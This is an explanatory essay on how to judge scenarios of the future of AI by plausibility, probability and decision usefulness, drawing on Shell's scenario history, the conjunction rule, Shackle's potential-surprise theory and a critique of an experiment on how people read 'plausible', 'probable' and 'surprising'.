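# Plausible, probable or useful: how to judge scenarios of the future of AI

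## Three ways to judge a scenario

A scenario is a description of one way the future could unfold. People write scenarios to help them think, usually producing a few different ones before a decision whose results will take years to show. The practice took shape in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Herman Kahn and his associates described different paths to a nuclear war for the US Air Force. Companies adopted it in the early 1970s, as Millett recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009). Governments and research groups now write scenarios about the future of AI.

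People who write and read scenarios disagree about what makes one worth using. Some require only that it be plausible, meaning that it could happen. Others want to know how probable it is. A third group judges it by its decision usefulness, meaning whether thinking about it would improve a decision. A scenario can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other two.

A forecast, by contrast, states what will happen or how likely it is, so people can score it afterwards. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. In spring 2026 the organisers asked how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The median expert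 answered 3.4 hours. Once the year is over, anyone can compare that answer with the actual result.

Nobody can score the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in that way. The British officials who wrote them, as a tool for testing policies, say that they are not predictions and put likelihood outside the scope of the work. They also expect the real future to mix elements of all five, so even in 2030 there may be no fact about which one "came true". (A writer can of course offer a scenario as a forecast, and then readers may hold it to a forecast's standard.)

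### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

Suppose a ministry of labour in a medium-sized country must decide before the end of 2026 what to prepare for by 2030. It has three proposals but money for only two: a retraining scheme for office workers, a team to test AI models before public services adopt them, and a manual fallback for benefit payments, which now run on a foreign company's AI model.

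Futurists would sort the futures these officials might consider into four classes. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces these classes to a 1978 taxonomy by Norman Henchey. It defines a possible future, roughly, as one that might happen, though perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet; its example is warp drive. A plausible future could happen on our current understanding of how the world works. A probable future is one we think likely, usually because current trends lead there, and a preferable future is one we think ought to happen.

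For the ministry, it is only possible that an AI will do every office job from a pocket device, using some undiscovered principle of computing. It is plausible that a foreign government will cut off access to the model behind the benefit payments. It is probable that office software will do more routine casework in 2030 than in 2026. The officials might prefer a future in which that software makes offices more productive without putting anyone out of work.

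The first three classes are nested, since every probable future is also plausible and every plausible future is also possible. Futurists therefore draw them as a cone opening out from the present, with probable futures at its centre. Preferable futures can lie anywhere in the cone, because people may want what is likely or what is outlandish. Voros treats all of these classes as subjective judgments that people make in the present, so an idea can change class. A Moon landing, for example, was once considered preposterous, but was later planned and carried out.

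The cone has no zone for decision usefulness. The closest concept is the wildcard, futurists' term for a low-probability event with a very large impact. According to Voros, a wildcard can fall anywhere outside the probable zone.

### How the criteria come apart

A scenario is plausible if people judge that it could happen, given what they know and a coherent account of how it would come about. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, collects the field's working definitions. A plausible scenario need not be likely, and plausibility does not rank scenarios, so planners treat all those in a set as equally plausible. The cut-off of the foreign model is plausible, and so are mass lay-offs of office workers and a stall in AI progress that leaves the retraining scheme without students. Plausibility helps the officials decide which scenarios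 to consider, but not which two of their three proposals to fund.

Probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a future is, and it obeys the rules of probability theory. It can be used to rank scenarios, but it requires a question precise enough to have an answer, and a precise question can leave out events that matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two models from the American company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a foreign ministry that paid benefits through one of them would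 still have lost access to it.

Decision usefulness is the degree to which considering a scenario would change or improve a choice. It depends on the options a person has. Considering the cut-off is quite useful to officials who could pay for a fallback, but hardly useful to a bakery that has few ways to prepare for it.

It is easy to find a future that is probable and useless. AI systems will almost certainly be more capable in 2030 than in 2026; the Government Office for Science team put this first among their findings, and expect some gains even if progress slows sharply. But all three of the ministry's proposals already presume it, so it gives no reason to pick one over another. (To officials who had assumed that AI would stand still, it would be news. Usefulness depends on what people believed beforehand.)

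A future can be plausible but improbable. Suppose the foreign government cuts off the model in the spring of 2028, during a trade dispute, and the ministry's reserve supplier goes bankrupt in the same quarter. Each part could happen, but hardly anyone would expect them all to happen together.

Without the date, the dispute and the bankruptcy, the scenario covers any cut-off longer than a month, and the officials might put its chance at 5%. Such a cut-off is still improbable, but if it happened, people who live on benefits would go unpaid. A few dozen trained clerks with a copy of the payment rules could prevent most of the harm. The officials would therefore base their spending on an improbable scenario, and their decision would probably be the same at 3% or at 10%. It depends on whether the chance is above the break-even probability, the point at which a precaution becomes worth its cost.

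An improbable future should not decide a policy just because it would be terrible. The institute's panel also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and at 1% if it progresses rapidly. One percent is a very high probability for a catastrophe of that size, and a government that could lower it would have reason to build policy around it. A labour ministry deciding whether to spend money on clerks or retraining courses probably has no way to lower it, so the estimate doesn't help the ministry set its budget.

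### The conjunction rule

The rule of probability that matters most for scenarios is that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it perhaps the simplest law of probability. It holds because every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, and there may be other futures in which A happens without B.

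A story with several steps comes true only if every step happens, so its probability is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose the officials write a story to support the retraining scheme and judge each step 80% likely, given the steps before it.

| Step in the story | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of the story so far |
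|---|---|---|
| AI models can do most routine office casework by 2028 | 80% | 80% |
| Large employers adopt them for it | 80% | 64% |
| Those employers cut office staff | 80% | 51% |
| Most of the dismissed workers find no comparable job within a year | 80% | 41% |
| Benefit claims overrun the ministry's budget by the end of 2030 | 80% | 33% |

Somebody who agrees with every line of this should still put the odds at two to one against the story coming true as written. With ten such steps, the probability falls to about 11%. The calculation does not assume that the steps are independent, because each 80% is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. A story with many steps is likely to come true only if each step is almost certain given the earlier ones. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. Steps in real scenarios are rarely that certain, and every date, company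 name or motive that a writer adds is another step. A detailed story is therefore nearly always improbable as a whole, even if each part is sensible.

A scenario that describes only an end state, and not the path to it, can still be improbable. Each of the Government Office for Science scenarios combines outcomes on six uncertainties, including how widely people adopt AI and how far nations cooperate. If each uncertainty had just two outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, with an average probability below 2%.

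Comparing the probabilities of two stories is therefore misleading when one is more detailed than the other. A ten-step story with an 80% chance at each step has a probability of about 11%, while a two-step story with a 50% chance at each step has a probability of 25%. The shorter story ranks higher mostly because it has fewer steps, even though each step of the longer one is far better supported. A fair comparison uses the same question for both, such as whether benefit claims will exceed the budget by the end of 2030, regardless of how that happens.

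A yes to that question is more probable than the five-step story, since an ordinary recession could also cause the overrun. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who estimate chances by imagining scenarios tend to judge an outcome produced by a chain of likely steps more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose the benefit payments could fail in ten unrelated ways, each with a 5% chance by 2030. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Officials who read a scenario for each cause and dismissed all ten as improbable would miss that combined risk.

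Intuition is a poor guard against this, because adding a well-chosen cause can make an outcome seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman found this effect even among professional forecasters. But they also wrote that scenarios can stir the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. Feasibility is close to what workshop practitioners mean by plausibility, and one coherent route to the outcome is enough to show it. The detail that helps a writer show that something could happen also lowers the chance that it will happen in exactly that way.

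### Who holds to which criterion

People who run scenario workshops mostly judge scenarios by their plausibility. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as exploring a few contrasting plausible futures without trying to predict. Millett lists the reasons these practitioners have given for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. Probabilities look more precise than anyone's knowledge is. They draw managers towards the "most likely" scenario, when a less likely one may pose the greater threat. And teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible, but seldom on how probable each one is.

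Millett reports, however, that some practitioners advise managers to consider all the scenarios in a set equally likely, which is itself a claim about probability. If four equally likely scenarios covered every case, each would have a probability of 25%, and nobody should believe that of four detailed stories. The practitioners need only the weaker claim that all the scenarios are equally plausible, meaning that all have passed the same test.

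Forecasters judge scenarios by their probability. Their best practical argument may come from Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of them with probabilities. Millett argues that managers typically do not treat scenarios equally, even when they are supposed to. They drift towards those that suit the company's habits and hopes, and assigning probabilities makes them consider a likely future they dislike. Having to defend those probabilities also exposes hidden assumptions.

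Decision analysts start from the choice that a scenario is meant to inform. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND paper on AI that could do most economically valuable work, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend the approach of defence planners, who prepare for cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding even when they think them unlikely. They also note the main danger of this approach, which is that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe. This objection is serious, because without at least a rough sense of probability, planners who judge scenarios by usefulness have no way to limit precautions and will always fund the most frightening scenario.

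Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, examined how the first two camps came to differ so much. They traced both words through the history of English and of scenario planning. They found that the literature had mostly treated "plausible or probable" as a choice between sides, and that this choice helped define the field's separate schools. They propose treating it instead as a range of methodological options, with many possible combinations of the two. Their paper is conceptual, and they call its findings tentative. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, give a reason to take this proposal seriously when they write that quality criteria for knowledge about the future can depend on what that knowledge is for.

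Such combinations are older than the proposal. In 1971 Ian Wilson's team at General Electric attached intuitive probabilities to four scenarios of the American consumer market, though Wilson gave up the practice after he moved to a consultancy and was influenced by Shell's planners. Millett answers the question in his title with "Yes, when...", and his conditions are enough time and money, a team at ease with probabilities, and managers who trust numbers.

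The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks is a current example. It described a world of slow AI progress, where AI is a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans, and asked respondents for probabilities and quantities in each. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 in the slow world and $70 billion in the rapid one. The labour ministry could do the same with benefit claims, but its officials would first have to decide which worlds to describe.

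## Shell and the Oxford school: plausibility instead of probability

The workshop practitioners' rule that a scenario need only be plausible comes largely from the Anglo-Dutch oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites an estimate by US government researchers that about 85% of the scenario studies they surveyed drew on Shell's process. The field's best-known success story, that Shell's scenarios predicted the 1973 oil shock, also comes from Shell and is only partly true.

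### From forecasts to scenarios

From 1965, Shell planned with a computer system that projected its business six years ahead. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company who later led the scenario team in London, came to distrust this kind of forecasting. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when conditions change, which is when a company most needs them.

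Adding probabilities had not solved the problem. In January 1971 Shell's planners finished a probabilistic study of what oil-producing governments would charge for their crude. They apparently could not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). The price passed both figures before the end of 1973. The study failed more because of a lack of imagination than because of its use of probability. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, recalls that when a Shell chairman had earlier asked him for a best guess of the price after 1976, he answered $10 to $12.

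Wack's first scenarios didn't help much either. In France he had combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, into four futures. They suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. The London team presented four global scenarios in 1971, and these were also seen as little help.

The planners made progress when they began to separate uncertainties from what Wack called predetermined elements, the outcomes that past events had already settled. In his example, anyone who knows that a heavy monsoon has hit the upper Ganges can say that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week. To find similar facts about oil, the planners studied the producing countries one by one. Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia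 had plenty of oil but would earn more from it than it could usefully spend. No country had both ample reserves and a use for all the money, so the planners expected producers to hold back output.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a supply disruption came in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate their share of oil revenue. In the B family, there was enough energy to meet demand. Many Shell managers believed in such a future, and the planners wrote the B scenarios largely to discredit it. One of these, which they called "three miracles", required companies to find enormous new reserves, producing countries to drain them for money they could not use, and supply to continue without interruption by war or accident, despite having no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in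 any one oil province, but very small in all provinces at once.

This is an example of the conjunction rule. Shell's planners put no probabilities on their finished scenarios, but they did use likelihood to argue managers out of expecting a comfortable future, and Wack describes the A family of scenarios as the most likely outcome.

### What the scenarios did, and the legend

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and oil prices quadrupled. Popular accounts, such as a profile in the magazine strategy+business, credit Wack with foreseeing the turbulence.

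He and his colleagues did foresee its direction. They were wrong about the date: as Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes, the crisis came two years earlier than they expected. They also underestimated its size. Jefferson reports that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel. In May 1973 the team did issue a single scenario of serious economic damage from an oil shortage, but they called it "an extreme assumption". Even the team's most famous image, of Shell as a canoeist approaching the rapids, may be later than the legend has it. Wack's article attaches it to the scenarios of 1973, while Jefferson finds it first in a report of October 1974 and credits a colleague, Gareth Price. (Jefferson is not a neutral witness, since he often disagreed with Wack at Shell and thinks his own predictions were better.)

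By Wack's own account, the 1972 scenarios changed little, and no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that a good document was not enough and that planners had to change how managers saw the world. In the next set he therefore made the disruption the baseline. He added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret having prepared too early. The planners considered both phantoms illusions but included them because they were useful for a decision. The embargo then persuaded most of the remaining doubters.

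Historians disagree about how much Wack's scenario work influenced Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenarios gained their authority later, through the "thought leader" industry of the late twentieth century. Fosbrook has also questioned whether Wack's work affected Shell's strategy at all. Turnbull, who used Wack's papers and British government archives, replies that it did influence the company, and that Shell also used the scenarios to press governments to save energy. Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell*, proposes that Shell used them to answer claims by OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, and others that oil was a limited resource. Using scenarios to persuade others would have given Shell its own reasons to prefer some plausible futures to others.

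At least one investment seems to have followed from the scenarios. In a 1971 scenario, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market, and Shell's head of planning later said that his team's work had led directly to investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of an American reactor business. It sold the stake in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. The nuclear scenario was plausible, but Shell also needed to know how likely it was before making such a large investment.

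### The eight stages of intuitive logics

Intuitive logics, the method that most people now learn as Shell's, differs somewhat from what Wack's team did. Former Shell planners at a consultancy, Global Business Network, developed it in the 1980s for managers with less time and money. It centres on a two-by-two matrix, the device that had disappointed Wack in France. Wilkinson and Kupers write that such matrices were never core to Shell's practice. Chermack and colleagues still describe intuitive logics as the standard method.

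In *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde set out a common version in eight stages. The labour ministry from the previous section could go through them as follows.

1. The group chooses a focal issue and a time horizon, sometimes after interviewing the people who will make the decisions. The officials choose the state of their benefit service in 2030.
2. It lists driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the focal issue. The officials list the price of AI models, employers' willingness to adopt them, dismissal law, trade disputes, export controls and interest rates, among others.
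3. It groups related forces into clusters and draws the causes and effects in each, ending in a single outcome. Cheap models, eager employers and weak dismissal law together determine the share of office jobs lost to AI. Trade disputes and export controls determine the longest interruption in access to the foreign model that runs benefit payments. A third cluster covers the ordinary business cycle. The group keeps only the clusters that matter most to the focal issue.
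4. For each cluster it names the two most "extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. The officials settle on 2% and 25% of office jobs lost, and on interruptions of one day and six months. For the business cycle they choose a mild boom and a deep recession.
5. It ranks the clusters by uncertainty and keeps the top two. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, the question here should be how little the group knows about whether the outcome will fall nearer the low extreme or the high one. The officials have decades of data on recessions, so they drop the business cycle.
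6. It crosses the two remaining clusters to make a matrix with four quadrants.
7. It notes what else would be true in each quadrant, drawing on all the driving forces and not only the two on the axes.
8. It writes a story for each quadrant, with the main events, their order, and who does what and why.

The officials' matrix might look like this:

| | Longest interruption: one day | Longest interruption: six months |
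|---|---|---|
| 2% of office jobs lost | Few new claimants, and payments arrive on time | Few new claimants, but existing ones go unpaid |
| 25% of office jobs lost | Many new claimants, and payments arrive on time | Many new claimants, and nobody can process their claims |

At the fourth stage, the officials keep only the outcomes they find plausible. If one official proposes that 60% of office jobs could go by 2030 and the others find this implausible, it will appear in none of the four stories, because the later stages only select and combine the outcomes that were kept. Nobody has to estimate its probability or give a reason for rejecting it. The matrix also leaves out intermediate outcomes, such as a loss of 10% of office jobs combined with a week's interruption, even though that might be more likely than any of the four stories.

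A group's sense of what is plausible can be badly wrong. Chermack and colleagues summarise a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote scenarios that took account of emerging commercial space companies. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. In 2020 a private company flew NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. (The discussions did help to bring about later partnerships with industry, so the rejected scenarios were not wasted.)

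Wack had at first used a much looser test, in which his team considered any scenario they could not show to be implausible by logical argument. Wilkinson and Kupers report that he gave it up because it let in too many scenarios. A stricter test has to rely on the group's intuition, and in an experiment reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues found that people understood "plausible" much as they understood "probable".

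### The case against probabilities

The probabilities of a set of rival outcomes must add up to 100%, so anyone who assigns them needs a complete list of outcomes that do not overlap. Shell's planners thought that nobody could write such a list for the distant future. Suppose the officials assign probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three futures for the benefit service, and then think of a fourth. To give it any probability, they must lower at least one of the existing figures, although they have learned nothing about those three futures. They could have included "something else" from the start, but it is hard to say how probable it is that something nobody has thought of will happen.

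This is a good argument against dividing 100% among four stories that don't cover every possibility. It is much weaker against putting a probability on a single precise event. Either the foreign model will be unavailable for more than a month before the end of 2030 or it won't, so the two outcomes cover every case. The officials could make their matrix complete too, by replacing the extremes with thresholds, such as more or less than 10% of office jobs lost. They could then put a probability on each quadrant, though not on the particular story they had written for it.

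Another objection is that probabilities distort the discussion of scenarios. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, reports Jefferson's account of why Shell left them out in the 1970s. They took attention away from the scenarios, and participants lost the motivation to examine unlikely futures that could do great damage. This is believable, but leaving probabilities out doesn't end the habit of looking for the most likely future. By the mid-1970s Shell's team usually offered three scenarios, and managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the team normally offered two.

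Critics also object that probabilities rest on past frequencies. We know that a fair coin lands heads half the time because people can toss coins repeatedly under similar conditions. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle contrasted such repeatable trials with what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which they are made and so can never be repeated. Shell, for example, could not repeatedly cut its refining capacity under the same conditions to measure how often doing so was profitable.

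Many forecasters would answer that a probability can also express a degree of belief, which needs no series of trials. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, argues that subjective probabilities also have drawbacks. Derbyshire and colleagues, in their paper on Keynes, use a tennis example to illustrate one of them, that a probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who knows that two players are evenly matched will give each a 50% chance of winning, and so may someone who has never heard of either, but only the well-informed person may be willing to bet. This drawback seems a reason to describe the evidence along with the number rather than to withhold the number.

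### Potential surprise

In the 1940s and 1950s Shackle developed an alternative to probability, which Derbyshire proposes as the theory that scenario planning lacks. People ask how surprised they would be if an outcome happened while they still saw the world as they do today, rather than how likely it is. The scale of surprise runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible.

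The scores need not add up to 1 or any other fixed total. The officials might give zero to both small and heavy job losses, and a moderate score to a six-month interruption. If somebody then thinks of another possibility, they give it a score without changing the others.

A person choosing between options finds, for each one, the gain and the loss that draw the most attention because they are large and not too surprising. For the manual fallback, the gain might be that people still receive their benefits during a six-month interruption, and the loss that trained clerks have nothing to do. For the retraining scheme, the gain might be that thousands of dismissed office workers find new jobs, and the loss that AI progress stalls and the courses have no students. The officials then pick the option with the pair of outcomes they prefer. Derbyshire sees the same way of thinking in intuitive logics,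 where the group also concentrates on two extreme but plausible outcomes. Shackle wrote to Jefferson of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios.

The theory also explains precisely how a story can be both plausible and improbable. On Shackle's scale, a chain of events is only as surprising as its most surprising step. In the ministry's five-step story about benefit claims, no step would surprise anyone much, so the whole story is hardly surprising, even though its probability is only 33%. Adding another unsurprising step would lower the probability further without making the story more surprising.

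The same feature makes the scale a poor guide to some risks. An outcome that can come about in several ways is as surprising as the least surprising of them, however many there are. If the ten unrelated ways the benefit payments could fail are equally surprising, then a failure of any kind is as surprising as a failure of one particular kind, although it is far more probable.

### The case for weights, and the Oxford reply

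Millett's main reply to the practitioners is that managers weight scenarios whether or not anyone gives them numbers. Shell's trouble with the middle scenario is evidence for this.

Millett also had a working alternative. At Battelle, an American research organisation, he and his colleagues built scenarios from as many as 24 factors instead of two. Each factor had two to four possible outcomes. Experts gave each outcome a starting probability and judged how far it would raise or lower the chances of the others. A computer program used these judgments to move every probability to 1 or 0, which left a set of outcomes that fitted together. It ranked the resulting scenarios by how often it produced them. The ranking is no more reliable than the experts' judgments, but other people can inspect and dispute those judgments.

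The need for weights is clearest when officials have to divide money. Suppose the manual fallback costs 2 million and would prevent 100 million in harm if access to the model failed. The break-even probability is 2%. If the officials compare only these costs and benefits, funding the fallback means acting as though the chance of failure is above 2%, and refusing means acting as though it is below, whether or not they name a figure. Even people who favour scenario stories accept part of this. Chermack and colleagues describe work by Smit and Moraitis, who find that such stories often lack the numbers a company needs to set a bid or time an investment, and who combine the stories with financial valuation methods.

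The practitioners' best reply is that their scenarios serve a different purpose. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, state the current rule of the method taught at Oxford University: "a good scenario is plausible, not probable." They hold that under deep uncertainty nobody can judge what is probable, but planners can challenge the "ghost scenario", their name for the future that an organisation's leaders already assume, often without having said so. To make managers notice this assumption, a planner needs an alternative that is credible, but not necessarily likely.

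One of their cases concerns AI. Early in 2025 Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, found that its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting the job market. At a workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale, and worked out how events could lead to each result by 2040. The strategy team settled on the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which varied the effect of AI on the demand for workers and the degree of government intervention. The executives used these scenarios to look for risks and opportunities in the company's strategy. Two of the article's four authors work for companies it describes, and the main benefit they report for Unum's strategy is greater clarity, which is hard to measure.

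*Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) describes how the engine maker Rolls-Royce went further. In its 2016 planning round, the company rejected any investment proposal that did not consider how each of three scenarios would affect the investment. This allowed scenarios to influence spending without probabilities. The scenarios were still weighted, however, because the planners had started with twelve and proposals had to address only the three they kept.

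Probability also plays a part in how the Oxford planners choose their scenarios. Ramírez and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one that is neither too improbable nor too familiar. To apply the first half, a group has to roughly judge likelihood, even if nobody writes down a number. The second half depends on what the users already believe, so it is closer to decision usefulness. The labour ministry's ghost scenario probably includes the assumption that the foreign model will always be available, because benefit payments already run on it. A story in which access fails for six months would be worth the officials' time even if they thought it unlikely, but they could not use it to work out how much to spend on clerks.

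## An experiment on "probable", "plausible" and "surprising"

A workshop group that asks for plausible outcomes relies on its members' sense of what could happen. Critics argue that this sense only reflects what is familiar to the members. If they are right, planners gain little by asking for plausible futures instead of probable ones, because people draw on the same experience to judge both.

Derbyshire and colleagues tested part of this charge with a controlled experiment. In one stage of intuitive logics, a group names a high and a low outcome for each cluster of driving forces. The researchers varied one word in the instruction for this stage. They concluded that "plausible" works much like "probable", and that planners should ask for "surprising" outcomes instead. This was a change of position for Derbyshire, the lead researcher, who had earlier used Shackle's theory of surprise to defend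 scenario planning's reliance on plausibility.

### Three words and two questions

The team recruited 264 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All were native English speakers with a university degree or equivalent. One question was how many COVID-19 deaths England would record in February 2022, and the other was what the median UK house price would be in August 2022. Both questions concerned Britain, but the paper does not state which country the participants lived in.

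For each question, participants studied a diagram of causes and a current figure, either 2,989 deaths a month or a price of £264,244. In the complex COVID-19 diagram, the causes included a vaccine-resistant variant, weak protection from existing vaccines, the end of quarantine rules and a rise in foreign travel. These led to more cases and hospital admissions, and then to more deaths. The simple diagram left out the variant and foreign travel. Each participant received a complex diagram for one question and a simple one for the other. They saw one version in which the causes raised the figure and another in which the causes lowered it, and then gave a high value and a low value.

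The team split the participants into three groups of about 88 people and asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and the third for "probable" values. The team expected the widest ranges from "surprising" and the narrowest from "probable". They also expected complex diagrams to produce wider ranges than simple ones, but found no significant effect of complexity.

Workshop facilitators ask for outcomes that are "extreme, yet still plausible", whereas the participants in this experiment read only the word "plausible". People asked for extreme outcomes may well give more extreme answers than these participants did. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the words mean to people than of how the full phrase affects their answers in a workshop.

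The average distance between the high and low values was as follows.

| Question and diagram | "Surprising" | "Plausible" | "Probable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| House price, simple | £174,251 | £100,123 | £66,413 |
| House price, complex | £212,619 | £82,857 | £85,378 |
| COVID-19 deaths, simple | 39,935 | 4,032 | 5,123 |
| COVID-19 deaths, complex | 10,120 | 10,739 | 5,172 |

For house prices, "surprising" produced ranges 1.7 to 2.6 times as wide as the other two words. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was much smaller and came entirely from people with the simple diagram, whose plausible ranges were about 50% wider than their probable ones. With the complex diagram, the plausible range was slightly narrower than the probable one.

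The COVID-19 averages are much less reliable. Among people who gave surprising values with the simple diagram, the standard deviation of the ranges was 124,269, about three times the average, so a few answers must have been enormous. The figures for the high values imply that at least one person answered with more than 400,000 deaths in one month. (The largest of a set of positive numbers is at least the average of their squares divided by their average, which here is about 407,000.) With the complex diagram, "surprising" did not produce the widest range. The word's apparent effect on estimates of deaths therefore comes from one subgroup of roughly 44 people, and mostly from a few of them. Medians would have been less sensitive to such answers than the means the team compared.

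### How strong the differences are

The paper's abstract reports no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable", but its results section reports one for house prices. The effect size is d = 0.27, meaning that the two averages differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The discrepancy depends partly on how one calculates the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of word had no effect.

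The p-values for these pairwise comparisons appear to be one-sided, so they count only differences in one direction. This is defensible because the team had predicted the direction, but they had planned their sample size for a two-sided test, which counts differences in both directions and is what most readers would assume. A two-sided test would double each p-value.

On a two-sided test, the ranges for "surprising" house prices remain significantly wider than those for both other words, with p-values still below 0.001. For COVID-19 deaths, the difference between "surprising" and "probable" is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p of about 0.03), but the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" is not (p of about 0.06). The small difference between "plausible" and "probable" for house prices is no longer significant, because its p-value rises from 0.039 to about 0.08. The abstract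 is therefore correct on this test, but the results section overstates the evidence.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out a difference between the two words. The 95% confidence interval around the effect size of 0.27 runs from about −0.03 to 0.57, so the house-price answers are compatible with the two words having the same effect, but also with "plausible" widening people's ranges by half a standard deviation. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 0.27 more than half the time. It gives good reason to doubt that "plausible" broadens people's thinking a lot, but much less reason to think that it has no effect.

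### Better foresight or obedience to a word

Derbyshire and colleagues recommend "surprising" because a wider range is more likely to include an extreme outcome. But any method of widening the range would have this advantage, including an instruction to double the distance between the two values. A surprising value is by definition far from what a person expects, so participants who understood the word had to widen their range. The experiment shows that they did, but they may only have been following the instruction.

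A fairer test is to compare the answers with what happened. The UK Health Security Agency's *COVID-19 confirmed deaths in England (to 31 March 2022)* gives 6,968 deaths for February 2022. The *UK House Price Index summary* (2022) gives an average price of £295,903 for August 2022. The experiment asked about a median, but the average is the right comparison because the baseline of £264,244 is also an average, according to Registers of Scotland, the Scottish property registry.

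The columns that the paper labels as differences from the baseline appear to contain the estimates themselves, because the high figure minus the low one equals the reported range. If so, the average low and high values can be compared with the outcomes.

| Question and diagram | "Surprising" | "Plausible" | "Probable" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price, simple | £191,525 to £365,776 | £215,673 to £315,797 | £232,517 to £298,930 | £295,903 |
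| House price, complex | £190,830 to £403,449 | £227,883 to £310,740 | £230,608 to £315,986 | £295,903 |
| COVID-19 deaths, simple | 1,138 to 41,095 | 1,661 to 5,693 | 1,531 to 6,654 | 6,968 |
| COVID-19 deaths, complex | 2,490 to 12,610 | 1,274 to 12,012 | 1,453 to 6,625 | 6,968 |

The house price was inside every range, so the extra width of the "surprising" ranges didn't help. Deaths more than doubled, and both "surprising" ranges included that outcome, compared with one of the two "plausible" ranges and neither of the "probable" ones.

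This is weak evidence for the team's proposal. The table gives only averages, which a few extreme answers can move a long way. It doesn't show how many participants gave a range that included the outcome. The misses for "probable" were also narrow, and they depend on which count of deaths is used. UKHSA's *COVID-19 confirmed deaths in England (to 28 February 2022)* at first gave 5,844 deaths for that month, which is inside both "probable" ranges. From 1 February 2022, the agency also included deaths after a reinfection, which the baseline had left out.

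(The timing of the experiment is also slightly uncertain. The paper dates it to August 2021 in one note and September in another, but HM Land Registry's *UK House Price Index for August 2021* (2021), with the house price that participants saw, came out on 20 October. At least some of them probably answered later than the paper states, and so had less of the future to predict.)

A range that includes the outcome is also not necessarily useful, because preparing for a wide range costs money. Suppose a health service had prepared for the average high value that people gave with the simple diagram. With the "surprising" figure, it would have had capacity for 34,127 more deaths than occurred, and with the "plausible" figure it would have been short by 1,275. Preparing for the surprising figure would have been better only if each unit of missing capacity did at least 27 times as much harm as an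 unused unit. That may be true for a hospital in a pandemic, but it probably isn't for the labour ministry's retraining courses.

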